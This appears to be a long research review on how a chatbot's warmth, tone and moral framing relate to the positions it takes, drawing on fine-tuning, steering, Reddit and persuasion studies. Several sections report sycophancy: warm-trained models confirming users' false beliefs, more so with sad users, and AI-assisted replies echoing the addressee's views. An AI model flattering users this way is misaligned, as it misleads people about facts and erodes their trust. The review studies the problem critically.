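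The training was supposed to change only the tone, but it also raised the models' error rates by 4.9 percentage points on trivia, 5.4 on disinformation, 8.4 on common falsehoods and 8.6 on medical questions. The average increase was 7.4 points, from starting rates of 4% to 35%. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, higher than any of these averages. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary (2026) gives the example of coughing to stop a heart attack, which most models will confirm is a hoax but a warmer one might call "an interesting response".

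The gap in error rate between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 percentage points when the user mentioned being sad. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and admiration for the model narrowed the gap to 5.2 points. When the user stated a false belief, for example that the capital of France is London, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. When the user also expressed an emotion, the gap was 12.1 points.

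Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so the team also trained three of the models on cold versions of the same conversations, rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from three points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The warm models did about as well as the original models on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest Llama, which did worse on knowledge. The warm models' answers were shorter, but adjusting for length barely reduced the effect. Asking a model in its system prompt to be warm had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

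Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible causes. People often soften the truth to be kind, so warm language and inaccuracy may occur together in the text that models learn from. Human raters may also have rewarded agreeable answers during earlier training.

### The dispute over the cause

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that much of the damage comes from training on conversations that are unlike the test questions. They trained three small models, of about eight billion parameters each, on 15,870 conversations from the same source. One version of the conversations kept the original responses, and another made them warm.

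The original responses often lowered scores as much as the warm ones did. On common falsehoods, Llama lost nine points with either set. On mathematics, the DeepSeek model lost 27 points with the original responses and 23 with the warm ones.

This is a good reason to doubt that warmth explains all the errors in small models, but it doesn't explain why cold training on the same conversations did so little harm. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the cold test only on their larger models, so small models may lose accuracy from any such training and larger ones mainly from warmth. In the comparison by Shi and colleagues, the neutral responses were the originals and the warm ones were rewrites, so they may differ in more than tone. Their sycophancy test also left little room for a decline, because the three models resisted the user's view only 4% to 6% of the time before training.

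Another of their experiments gives some support to the original finding. They built a smaller training set from tasks like those in the tests and made two versions. One was warm throughout, and the other matched its tone to the task: direct for mathematics, firm for prompts that invited sycophancy, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. On a test of whether models contradicted their own beliefs under pressure, uniform warmth lowered all three models' scores by 9 to 23 points. The varied tone did better than uniform warmth for every model, and raised Qwen's score by 20 points. The firm examples probably taught the models to disagree as well as how to word disagreement, so this isn't a pure test of tone. But it suggests that a model can learn to be warm in some situations without giving in to pressure in others.

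Shi and colleagues also added emotional lines to factual questions. All the models they tested became more honest under pressure, but medical reasoning usually got worse. Llama's accuracy there fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed users to crisis services instead of answering.

### Position and emotion inside the model

While a model processes text, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers. Researchers can find a "direction" for a property, such as anger, by averaging these numbers over texts that have the property and subtracting the average for texts that don't. They can then add the direction to a layer's numbers while the model writes, which is called steering, to see whether it affects the output. If position and tone were fully separate, steering one would leave the other unchanged.

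Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to look for a political direction in Llama 3.1 8B. Tam found one about halfway through the model that placed a random Republican tweet further towards the Republican end than a random Democratic one about 94% of the time. Tam then steered the model as it completed 150 political sentences.

Sometimes the position flipped between the leftward and rightward completions. Medicare for All was "more equitable and effective" in one and "a nightmare for taxpayers" in the other. In other cases only the tone changed. Both completions about Obamacare opposed repeal, but the leftward one had a Democratic senator calling repeal "reckless", while the rightward one cited medical associations. The model also attributed invented statements to real politicians.

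So the same direction affects both position and register. This is partly a result of the method, because Republicans and Democrats in Congress differ in both, and nothing in the training required separating them. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) also shifted models' politics by changing their internal activity, in several languages, but it measured political leaning rather than tone.

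The most detailed work on emotion is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026). They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, then used the stories to find a direction in the model's activations for each emotion. Steering the model with these directions changed the emotional content of its text and also how sycophantic the model was. According to a summary in *The Geometry of Yes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sycophancy was linked to positive emotions such as happy, loving and calm, and suppressing those emotions made the model harsher. The researchers stress that the results don't imply that the model feels anything.

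Praise looks easier to separate from agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In one version of Qwen 3, the directions for agreeing with true claims and with false claims were almost identical in the early layers (0.99) and almost unrelated by layer 25 (0.07). The praise direction's similarity to both stayed below 0.2 in every layer. Steering the model towards more praise hardly changed how often it agreed, and the reverse was also true. Two other models showed a similar pattern. But the main tests used simple sums and facts, and the praise was a remark added to the answer. A tone such as grief or cheerfulness runs through a whole text, so it may be harder to isolate.

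*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports a less clean separation, in which a direction meant to capture sycophancy captured agreement in general. The model's rate of sycophantic agreement also varied with the framing of the prompt, from 93% with a casual framing to 5% with a neutral one and 2% with an expert one.

How separate tone and position are may depend on the model. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared the direction for warmth with the direction for complying with harmful requests. The two overlapped a lot in Llama 3.1 8B but only a little in the Mistral and Qwen models. But complying with a harmful request is different from agreeing with an opinion, and none of these studies measured the overlap between a position on an issue and an emotional tone. The tweets that Mohammad and colleagues labelled for both would be a good place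 to start.

### How far the two are independent

The experiments suggest that a model's position is partly independent of its wording and tone. A model can rewrite a text in a different tone when told to keep the content, and researchers can increase a model's praise without increasing its agreement. Most answers also stay the same when the wording or tone changes. Loaded terms didn't reverse the position in about five out of six pairs, even for the open-weight models, and warmth training added about seven errors per hundred questions.

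Coupling between tone and position appears when someone changes one without controlling the other. It is strongest in certain models and with users who are sad, lonely or distressed, and it usually moves the answer towards the user's view or away from open disagreement. A developer who makes a chatbot warmer would therefore need to recheck its answers. The size of the effect on political or moral positions is still unclear, because the warmth experiments mostly used questions with right answers. Ibrahim and colleagues report only early evidence that warm models also affirm users too readily when giving personal advice.

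## Position and hostility in real political conversations

In an experiment, researchers choose the prompt and see exactly what the model writes. In ordinary use, people decide when to ask for help and what to post, so a change in position or tone may come from the person, the model or both. Two large studies look at text from ordinary use, but neither measured a chatbot's replies. One covers Reddit comments that people posted before and after ChatGPT's release, an unknown share of them with help from AI. The other covers conversations with chatbots but scored only the users' messages.

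The August 2026 version of *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, by Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, covers 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. It reports that ideological polarization, the distance between the two sides' positions, and affective polarization, the hostility between them, moved in opposite directions. Earlier research mostly found that they rise together.

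### Scoring slant from speeches in Congress

Wang and colleagues inferred people's positions from their vocabulary. They identified the phrases that each party used more often in speeches in Congress in 2021. "Gun violence" and "voting rights act" count as liberal, and "illegal immigrants" and "gas prices" as conservative. They gave each comment a slant score from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative), then classed each person as liberal-leaning, conservative-leaning or neutral based on the average score of their comments from June to November 2021.

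This score measures wording at least as much as position. Someone who complains that "voter ID laws" keep poor people from voting uses a Republican phrase to make a Democratic argument. At least half of the comments scored zero. The scores also had little in common with those of seven other political classifiers, and even the closest match explained only about 0.1% of the variation.

The team measured toxicity with a program that estimates what share of readers would call a comment toxic. They measured hostility by how close a comment's words are in meaning to "hate", a method that agreed with experts 74% of the time. Words such as "racist" and "intolerance" are also close to "hate", so a calm comment about hate crime laws might score as hostile. Both measures mainly assess how a comment is expressed. Another program scored anger, fear, surprise and sadness.

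### Before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The researchers compared each person's comments in the three months before that date with their comments in the three months after. They then subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier to remove changes that happen every winter. The table shows the remaining change.

| | Liberal-leaning authors | Conservative-leaning authors | Standard deviation of all comments |
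|---|---|---|---|
| Slant (−1 to 1) | −0.0030 | +0.0026 | 0.035 |
| Hostility | −0.0039 | −0.0043 | 0.121 |
| Toxicity (0 to 1) | −0.0022 | −0.0017 | 0.325 |

All of these changes are less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Wang and colleagues make them sound larger by calculating that the change in slant would move a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side, and that the change in toxicity would move one into roughly the least toxic fifth. Small changes can shift a comment's rank this much because most comments score close to zero. The median toxicity is 0.003, so the typical comment was already hardly toxic. The fall in toxicity was also only weakly significant, although it was clearer when the team averaged each person's comments by day.

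Emotion scores barely changed among liberal and conservative authors, with none moving by more than 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the hostility result is right, people became slightly less hostile without becoming noticeably less angry.

The two main results came from different people. Slant changed about four times as much among the less active 90% of authors as among the most active 10%. The less active authors' comments also became about three words longer, relative to the year before, and looked more machine-written. Hostility fell mostly among the most active authors, whose comments showed little sign of AI use.

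The researchers found that replies they classed as AI-assisted moved further from the writer's usual slant than other replies did, towards the side of the person being answered. They attribute this to sycophancy. Replies to allies therefore became more partisan and replies to opponents more moderate, with a larger effect among allies. The researchers also suggest that the politeness of AI-assisted comments spread to people who weren't using AI.

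If this is right, the result is close to agreement in the wrong tone. A furious liberal would get more agreement from fellow liberals than before, but in milder language.

### Which comments involved AI?

Nobody knows which comments people wrote with AI, so the researchers looked at length, passive verbs, how predictable the words were, and a score from an OpenAI detector built for GPT-2, a 2019 model. When they analyzed replies, they counted a comment as AI-assisted if the detector rated it among the 30% least human.

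The detector doesn't seem to work well on this forum. It gave the average comment a 28.6% probability of being human, although only three of the 12 months in the data came after ChatGPT's release. It gave a quarter of all comments a probability below 1%, lower than the 13% it gave a comment openly presented as ChatGPT's take.

Other estimates of AI use are far lower. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, found that AI text on r/politics peaked at 1.28% of long comments, in September 2023. They set a strict threshold, and loosening it a little doubled their estimate for Reddit as a whole. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) found almost no AI text on Reddit before ChatGPT and only a low level afterwards. Even the GPT-2 detector flagged just 1.7% of 59,947 Reddit posts in *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). The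 comments on r/politics may be too short for that detector, since half have 21 words or fewer.

Most of the "AI-assisted" comments were therefore probably written by people. The detector's errors aren't random, so Wang and colleagues' argument that random errors average out over millions of comments doesn't apply. Comments the detector rates as less human are longer. A longer reply has more room for phrases from the Congress list, including phrases it repeats from the comment it answers. So the echo may be partly due to the length of the replies, whoever wrote them.

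### Did the two sides move apart?

Other events in the same months could also have changed what people wrote. The midterm elections were on 8 November, and on 19 December a congressional committee recommended criminal charges against Donald Trump. To address this, the researchers ran tests in which they pretended ChatGPT had come out earlier. When they moved the date back six months or a year, the two sides appeared to move closer together. When they used the date of the midterms, both sides moved very slightly to the left. They conclude that neither the election nor an existing trend explains the polarization.

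The tests are evidence against a long-running trend towards polarization. But it is odd that the two sides converged so neatly at the fake dates, and the regression tables suggest why. In the winter after ChatGPT's release, slant hardly changed among liberal authors (−0.0001) or conservative authors (−0.0003). In the winter before, both groups had moved towards the centre by 0.0029. Nearly all of the estimated effect comes from that earlier movement not recurring. The researchers acknowledge that the polarization is relative to the previous year and not an absolute divergence.

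The earlier movement may come from how people were sorted into camps. Suppose a woman who rarely comments mentions "gun violence" in October 2021 because of a story in the news. That phrase gets her classified as a liberal. In December she writes about something else, so her score returns to zero and she seems to have become more moderate. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It would affect the comparison year, because the months used for sorting ended just as that year's "after" period began. By the winter of 2022 the sorting was long over, so this regression would already have happened.

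The tests with fake dates fit this explanation. Scores moved away from the centre in June 2021, when the sorting period began, and back towards the centre in December 2021, when that period ended. They barely moved at the same points in the other years tested. Chance has the most influence on the scores of people who rarely comment and people with the most extreme scores, which would also explain why the effect was largest in those groups. Sorting people by comments from before June 2021 and leaving those comments out of the comparison would show whether any polarization remains.

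Comparing a forum with itself a year earlier has misled researchers on other questions too. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, tested 66 fake release dates for ChatGPT. After the real release, posts to forums for idle curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive, fell by 18% compared with hobby forums, but they had already been falling by about 18% a year for at least five years.

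### Did AI make people more civil?

The fall in hostility is better supported, because it happened in the winter after ChatGPT's release and hostility had hardly changed the winter before. But its cause is unclear. The three months before the release included the midterm campaign and the three months after did not, so people may have calmed down because the election was over. The published tests with fake dates cover slant, not hostility, so they can't rule this out.

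Hostility also fell in comments that the detector judged to be human, and by similar amounts whether people were replying to allies or opponents. Among conservatives, it fell by 0.0058 in replies to other conservatives and 0.0055 in replies to liberals. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that AI changed the norms of the whole forum. The end of the campaign is a simpler explanation, because if AI wrote only a few percent of comments, its politeness would have had to spread to everyone else within three months.

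Experiments give better evidence that AI can improve political conversations, because the researchers know who used it. In *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (2023), an AI suggested ways for randomly chosen people to reword their messages during political arguments. They could accept, edit or ignore each suggestion, and the conversations improved. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people talked with a version of GPT-4.1 that spoke for one of the parties and agreed or disagreed with them. Conversations that challenged partisan expectations reduced polarization. However, the researchers set up the conversations in both studies, and the Reddit data are only weak evidence that ChatGPT made a whole forum more civil.

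### What people write to chatbots

In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) examined 4.3 million conversations with chatbots from 2023 to 2025. They come from three public collections, drawn from a free ChatGPT service, a site for comparing models, and conversations that users shared through public links. GPT-4.1 mini labelled the users' messages, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as a second coder. Their judgments of which messages were political agreed with human coding 85% of the time.

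Politics came up in 3.9% of conversations, and people rarely argued about it. About 65% of political messages asked for information or an explanation, 25% asked for help with writing or documents, and 9% gave an opinion or an argument. Users stated a position in 8% of political conversations on the ChatGPT service, 11% of those on the comparison site, and 28% of shared political conversations. So a chatbot usually has no stated position to agree with, though the user may well hold one without stating it.

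When users did take a position, Zu scored how extreme it was and how emotionally charged the language was, from 0 for calm to 3 for hostile. The correlation between the two was only 0.19 to 0.23. Disagreement between the two models' ratings accounts for some of that weakness, but a rough correction raises the correlation only to about 0.3. A person's politics are therefore a poor guide to how heated they are, and a chatbot that based its tone on them would often choose the wrong one.

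A single event can still raise both position-taking and emotional language. After the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Trump on 6 November, the share of political conversations in which someone took a position rose by 8.5 percentage points among users in the United States, and the share with emotionally charged language rose by 6.4 points. Where users took a position, it also became more extreme, and the emotional score rose by 0.55. Position-taking rose just as much in conversations about other political topics as overall. Users in other countries also talked about politics more, but their conversations didn't show the other changes.

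The exact timing is less certain, because the estimates shrank sharply when Zu moved the cutoff six hours later. Even so, a tone that suited an American user on Monday might have sounded wrong by Wednesday, even if the user's politics hadn't changed. The study can't show whether the chatbots' tone changed too, but the collections include their replies, so someone could score them the same way.

### How readers responded

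Votes are the closest measure of readers' reactions in these data. La Cava and colleagues found that AI comments on r/politics received higher vote scores than human comments in two months of 2024, close to the election. If we picked one comment of each kind at random, the AI comment would have the higher score about 30 percentage points more often than the lower one.

Those readers may have liked the arguments more than the tone. In discussion forums, the AI comments expressed less conflict than human ones and contained more facts and admiration, which makes an ally easier to get along with. But they also expressed less emotional support and less sense of shared experience, so such an ally may also be more distant.

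A vote combines a reader's opinion of the position, the tone and the quality of the argument. Someone who agreed with a comment but found it cold might have voted for it anyway or scrolled past, and the data would not show why. To find out, researchers would have to ask readers for their opinion of the issue before they read the comment and of its tone afterwards.

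## Persuasion experiments that change the moral argument

Experiments on moral reframing can separate a reader's view of a position from their view of how someone argued for it, which votes on Reddit can't do. Researchers write several arguments for the same position, each appealing to different values, and randomly assign each person one to read.

Most of these researchers want to know how to persuade opponents, so a typical experiment gives conservatives an argument that uses loyalty or purity to support a liberal policy. Liberals usually take part too, and they read the same argument for a policy they already support, made in moral terms meant for conservatives. Their situation is similar to that of someone whose chatbot agrees with them for the wrong reasons, although people wrote these arguments.

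### The original experiments

In *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, Feinberg and Willer (2013) began with how campaigners talk about the environment. Coders rated 51 online videos and 232 newspaper opinion pieces for the five moral foundations, and harm/care scored highest in both. Feinberg and Willer suspected that conservatives were less concerned about the environment partly because campaigners mostly used arguments that appeal to liberals.

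To test this, the researchers recruited 308 Americans through Craigslist and gave each person one of three texts. One described the destruction people were causing to the environment and urged readers to protect it, with photos of tree stumps, a barren reef and cracked earth. Another described how filthy the environment had become and urged readers to clean it up, with photos of smog, a forest full of rubbish and a person drinking dirty water. The third was about the history of neckties.

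Among the more conservative participants, pro-environmental attitudes were 0.60 points higher after the purity text than after the harm text, and 0.39 points higher than after the necktie text. Liberals and conservatives who read the purity text no longer differed in these attitudes. Conservatives also felt more disgust after the purity text than after the harm text, which statistically accounted for part of the effect. The texts therefore differed in emotional tone as well as moral register, and the experiment can't show which mattered more.

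Six further studies by the same pair covered other issues. In the first two, they asked people to write an argument that would win over the other side, with a chance of a $50 bonus for those who succeeded. Only 9% of the liberals, who argued for same-sex marriage, appealed to values more typical of conservatives, and 34% contradicted those values. Only 8% of the conservatives, who argued for making English the official language, appealed to values more typical of liberals.

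The other four studies tested reframed arguments. For same-sex marriage, for example, the usual argument was that the law should treat all citizens equally, and the reframed one was that same-sex couples are loyal Americans who love their country. The table shows how much the reframed argument changed support for each position, on scales from 1 to 5.

| Position | Participants | Reframed argument | Effect on the side that usually opposes it | Effect on the side that usually supports it |
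|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Affordable Care Act ("Obamacare") | 258 | Purity: uninsured people spread disease | +0.38 compared with a fairness argument | No significant difference |
| High military spending | 306 | Fairness: the military helps poor people get ahead | +0.52 compared with a loyalty and authority argument | −0.02 |
| Same-sex marriage | 261 | Loyalty: same-sex couples are patriotic | +0.58 compared with a fairness argument, +0.52 compared with a neutral text | −0.44 compared with a fairness argument, −0.21 compared with a neutral text (not significant) |
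| English as the official language | 278 | Fairness: immigrants would get better jobs and face less discrimination | +0.42 compared with a neutral text | −0.02 |

In their review *Moral reframing* (2019), Feinberg and Willer attribute such effects mainly to readers seeing the position as agreeing with their values. In the marriage experiment, conservatives rated the loyalty argument as resonating more with their values than the fairness argument, and this difference statistically accounted for their greater support. The study on official English gave more direct evidence, because participants filled in a questionnaire about their values before reading anything. The fairness argument raised support by 0.48 points among people who gave fairness a lot of weight, but not among those who gave it little.

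The figures for "liberals" and "conservatives" are estimates for people one standard deviation to the left or right of the average participant, and the samples leaned left. The "conservative" in the environment study therefore scores only about 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, barely to the right of the middle. In the four later experiments, the score ranges from about 4.5 to 5.

### Readers who already agreed

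The last column of the table covers people who read a defence of their own side's position in the other side's terms. Their support for military spending and for making English the official language hardly changed. Conservatives found the fairness argument for military spending at least as persuasive as the one about loyalty and authority. In the environment study, liberals gave similar answers whichever text they read.

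The exception is same-sex marriage, which liberals supported 0.44 points less after reading the loyalty argument than after reading the fairness argument. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.049, where the usual limit is 0.05), and neither group differed clearly from liberals who had read an article about skiing. The loyalty argument may have put some of them off, or the fairness argument may have encouraged them. The results also imply that liberals rated the loyalty argument about half a point lower on how well it resonated with their values, so they did notice the mismatch.

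The researchers think a ceiling effect probably explains why arguments had so little influence on people who already agreed. Liberals' average support for same-sex marriage was 4.54 out of 5, so no argument could have raised it much. But their support could have fallen a lot if patriotic language had badly alienated them. The results for conservatives are a weaker test, because conservatives value fairness too and many of these participants were close to the political centre.

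*Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* adds six comparisons from the 2016 presidential campaign. In one study, 397 Americans read one of two attacks on Donald Trump. The fairness attack accused him of discriminating against Muslims, and the loyalty attack accused him of disloyalty to his country, for example by dodging the draft during the Vietnam War. Conservatives rated their likelihood of voting for him at 56 out of 100 on average after the loyalty attack and 75 after the fairness attack.

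A second study, with 392 people, did the same for Hillary Clinton. Liberals' likelihood of voting for her was 63 after a fairness attack and 76 after a loyalty attack. The evidence was weaker, because the tests of whether liberals and conservatives responded differently were not statistically significant. Neither study had a group that read no attack, so it is unclear whether the matched attacks lowered support or the mismatched ones raised it.

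Most liberals already opposed Trump and most conservatives already opposed Clinton, so the attacks matched their views. The study measured warmth towards each candidate, acceptance of them as president and likelihood of voting for them. On all three measures, for both candidates, these readers were slightly more favorable to the candidate when the attack appealed to the other side's values.

The only significant difference was in conservatives' acceptance of Clinton as president, which averaged 26 out of 100 after the fairness attack and 10 after the loyalty attack. With fewer than 40 conservatives in each group and six comparisons, that could easily be chance. Even if the difference is real, it may have little to do with register. The fairness attack criticised Clinton for accepting millions from Wall Street banks for a few speeches, and some conservatives may not have considered that much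 of an offence. An argument in the wrong moral register can fail simply because the reader doesn't accept one of its premises.

None of these experiments asked what readers thought of the person making the argument. An experiment by Jan Voelkel and Robb Willer comes closest. In it, according to Feinberg and Willer's review, a candidate with left-wing economic policies gained support from conservatives and moderates by presenting his platform in terms of patriotism and tradition. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) reports that he did so without losing support among liberals.

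Support for a candidate measures this only roughly, since a liberal may vote for someone's policies while finding the patriotic language tiresome. People can also keep a position but lose trust in whoever argued for it. A woman who has supported same-sex marriage for 20 years is unlikely to change her mind because a chatbot defends it with talk of patriotism, but she might conclude that the chatbot doesn't understand why she cares, and ask someone else next time.

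### How reliable is matching?

If readers respond to whether an argument matches their values, mismatched arguments should do worse across many issues, but the evidence for this is mixed.

Jansson and Strimling asked 375 Americans for their views on nine issues, then asked them again roughly a week later. Before answering the second time, one group read short arguments based on care and fairness, another read arguments based on loyalty, authority and purity, and a third read none. On same-sex marriage, for instance, the first group read that a ban is discrimination, and the second read that stable marriages make a stable society. The table shows the average change in agreement, on a scale from −100 to 100.

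| | No arguments | Care and fairness | Loyalty, authority and purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | −3.3 | +5.6 | −5.5 |
| Conservatives | −3.5 | +5.7 | +4.5 |

Arguments from care and fairness worked on both liberals and conservatives, while the others worked only on conservatives. This fits the earlier finding by Graham, Nosek and Haidt that conservatives consider harm more relevant to morality than purity. If models rely heavily on care and fairness, as Kirgis's results suggest, their arguments may sound less foreign to conservatives than party stereotypes imply. The results also suggest that a model that talked about tradition and sacredness would have more trouble with liberals than a model that talked about care and fairness would have with conservatives.

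The arguments from loyalty, authority and purity didn't clearly drive liberals away, because their average change was close to that of liberals who read nothing. But the arguments may put some readers off. In a result the researchers hadn't predicted, people who read them moved further from the position if they valued care and fairness more. The nine positions included some that most liberals already hold, such as support for universal healthcare, and others that many oppose, such as protecting the military budget. The averages combine both kinds, so they can't show whether the arguments also put off readers who already agree.

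Kaplan, Vaccaro and colleagues (2023), in *Moral reframing of messages about mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic*, found that appealing to a value the audience holds isn't enough to persuade them. They showed 597 American conservatives one of five short videos. One presented masks as a way to protect the community and the country, and another as a way to preserve personal liberty by avoiding lockdowns. A third gave only scientific information, a fourth combined all three approaches, and the fifth didn't mention masks.

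The loyalty video reduced opposition to masks compared with the unrelated video, and the difference was still there a week later. The liberty video had no significant effect, even though "it's my choice" was the reason conservatives most often gave for not wearing a mask. Kaplan and colleagues think that people who doubted masks worked may not have believed that masks would keep them free, even if the argument appealed to a value they held.

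The combined video also reduced opposition at first, but the effect had faded a week later. Feinberg and Willer suggest in their review that other arguments can obscure a moral one. If so, a chatbot that lists every consideration it can find may weaken the one that would have mattered to the reader. The planned analyses found no significant effect on mask-wearing itself, and only an exploratory one found that people who had seen the loyalty video wore masks more around friends and family. The participants reported wearing masks in crowded places most of the time anyway, so many of them were probably not opponents.

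Matching arguments to people's moral values did worse in Britain. Mobayed and Sanders (2022), in *Moral Foundational Framing and Its Impact on Attitudes and Behaviours*, gave 1,076 people texts in favour of refugees that appealed to care, fairness, loyalty or sanctity. The loyalty and sanctity texts didn't persuade people who rated those values highly, and people who cared a lot about loyalty responded better to the care text. The comparison with the control group is unreliable because that group read about lobbyists and voting systems instead of refugees, which the researchers consider a serious flaw.

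The British result is still useful for the question of agreement, because most participants were sympathetic. About 65% supported a policy of admitting 5% more refugees, and Labour voters outnumbered Conservative voters by more than two to one. Afterwards, the researchers invited everyone to sign a petition and to give 20p of their £1 payment to a refugee charity. The text people had read made no detectable difference to whether they signed or donated. If a mismatched moral appeal had strongly discouraged sympathisers, the effect should have shown up in this sample. Smaller effects could have gone unnoticed, and the researchers didn't measure people's opinions before they read the texts.

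A much larger body of research supports matching in general. In *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior*, Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022) combined 702 experiments, involving 206,482 people in total, that tested whether a message is more persuasive when it matches the reader's motivations, such as goals, needs or values. The average effect was a correlation of 0.20, so matching explained about 4% of the variation in people's responses. That is small, but other ways of tailoring a message usually have effects less than half as large.

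Matching appeared most effective when researchers compared a matched message with one that conflicted with people's motivations. This suggests that a conflicting message persuades less than a neutral one, so some of the apparent benefit of matching comes from the weakness of the message it was compared with. But the 702 experiments cover advertising, health advice and appeals for volunteers as well as politics, and "conflict" can mean much more than a difference in moral register. For example, a message about the benefits to society may do little to persuade someone who volunteers in order to meet people, even if it doesn't sound wrong to them.

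Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues also found that matching had larger effects when researchers had created the motivation than when they had only measured it. A chatbot often has to guess a user's values from a few lines of text, so its matching may have a smaller effect than these averages suggest.

### The cost of moral arguments

Even a persuasive moral argument can have side effects. *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes* (Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments with 2,151, 1,590 and 1,015 Americans. Participants read about either crime-surveillance technology or hiring algorithms. Some read a neutral description, and others read an argument against the technology. The argument was either moral (the technology is harmful, unfair or a threat to freedom) or practical (it is costly and inefficient).

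The moral and practical arguments reduced support by similar amounts, between 0.42 and 0.78 standard deviations. But the moral arguments also strengthened people's sense that the issue was a matter of right and wrong, by 0.16 to 0.55 standard deviations. The practical arguments weakened that sense by 0.10 to 0.20, although the change was marginally significant in the first experiment.

In the third experiment, participants also played a negotiation game for money. The researchers told each person that they were paired with someone who held the opposite view. Both players chose one of six policies, from using the algorithm fully to not using it at all, and got a deal only if they chose the same one. People who had read the moral argument offered their opponent 0.16 standard deviations less than people who had read the neutral description. They also gave more support to an imaginary politician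 who agreed with them and refused to compromise. The practical argument didn't make people more willing to compromise in the game than the neutral description did.

These results combine supporters of the technology with people who already opposed it, but the side effect can occur without changing anyone's mind. Suppose a warehouse manager dislikes his company's hiring software because it keeps rejecting good applicants. He asks a chatbot to help him prepare for a meeting about the software, and the chatbot agrees with him but describes the software as morally wrong. He might arrive with the same opinion but be less willing to accept a trial period. He probably wouldn't complain about the chatbot's tone, because he might have come to share it.

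Kodapanakkal and colleagues originally planned their first experiment to test reframing. They expected arguments about harm to work best on people whose attitudes were based on harm, and arguments about liberty to work best on people whose attitudes were based on liberty, but they found no such pattern. The experiment had more than 2,000 participants, which makes it one of the larger experiments to show no matching effect, though it concerned a technology on which the two parties don't have well-known positions.

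### Objections on grounds of integrity

Some people who understand reframing don't want to use it. In a follow-up to the six studies, 171 liberals who read both arguments for same-sex marriage had to choose the one that would work better on conservatives, and 105 conservatives made the equivalent choice about military spending. About 64% of the liberals and 85% of the conservatives picked the reframed argument. Yet 20% of those liberals and 6% of those conservatives said they wouldn't send it, even if they wanted to persuade the other side.

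They may have felt that using the argument would mean endorsing values they reject. A supporter of same-sex marriage might believe that equal rights shouldn't depend on anyone's patriotism, and that praising gay couples for loving their country concedes too much. Supporters might also worry that borrowing the other side's values could make those values more respectable and help opponents in the next argument.

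The objection changes when an adviser has many audiences. A veteran and his daughter might both support same-sex marriage, and a chatbot might give him an argument about loyalty and her one about equality. Both arguments may be sound and suit their readers. But if the two compared answers, they might wonder whether the chatbot gave its best reasons or just the ones most likely to please them. The reframing experiments couldn't measure this reaction because each participant read only one version.

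A mismatch might even have an advantage. An ally whose reasons differ from the reader's is at least not obviously flattering them, and the reader may learn that people can reach the same position from different values, but only if they believe the reasons are sincere.

### When a model does the reframing

In the early studies, one obstacle to moral reframing was that few people think of it. A language model removes that obstacle because it can reframe an argument in seconds, but reframing isn't necessarily its best way to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had models talk with people about hundreds of political issues and varied the instructions. Compared with models simply told to persuade, those told to focus on facts and evidence were more persuasive, and those told to use moral reframing were less persuasive.

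This study tested persuasion, so it doesn't show how the models' moral language sounded to users who already agreed. But it gives developers a reason not to assume that moral tailoring will make a chatbot's answers more convincing. It also fits Kodapanakkal and colleagues' finding that practical arguments can persuade as well as moral ones, with less risk of hardening people's views.

Models might do better if they found out what a person values before choosing an argument. Feinberg and Willer's review describes a field experiment in which door-to-door canvassers argued for abortion rights. Their appeals worked when they used a moral value that the resident had brought up earlier in the conversation. A chatbot could wait for the same kind of cue, but it might have to wait a long time, because most people who asked about politics in the conversations Zu studied didn't state a position, let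 alone the values behind it.

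## Experiments on rudeness from one's own side

The reframing experiments mostly measured whether readers changed their minds, and the Reddit data on hostility covered only what people wrote. Research on political incivility covers what audiences think of the speaker. In many of these studies, a politician or broadcaster on the audience's own side says something insulting, and the researchers measure whether the audience thinks less of that person. Among studies of human speakers, these come closest to testing agreement in the wrong tone, although the target of the rudeness is usually an opponent and not someone in the audience.

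### Do insults please the base?

Many people in American politics believe that insults work as "red meat" for a politician's most devoted supporters. When Donald Trump mocks an opponent at a rally and the crowd cheers, commentators conclude that his base likes him more for it. If they are right, rudeness should raise a politician's approval among the keenest supporters, even if everyone else dislikes it.

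Frimer and Skitka (2018), in *The Montagu Principle*, tested this with two observational studies and four experiments, which had 4,837 participants. The title refers to the writer Mary Wortley Montagu, who claimed in 1756 that "civility costs nothing and buys everything". They treated civility as politeness, meaning speech that shows respect for others and lets them avoid embarrassment.

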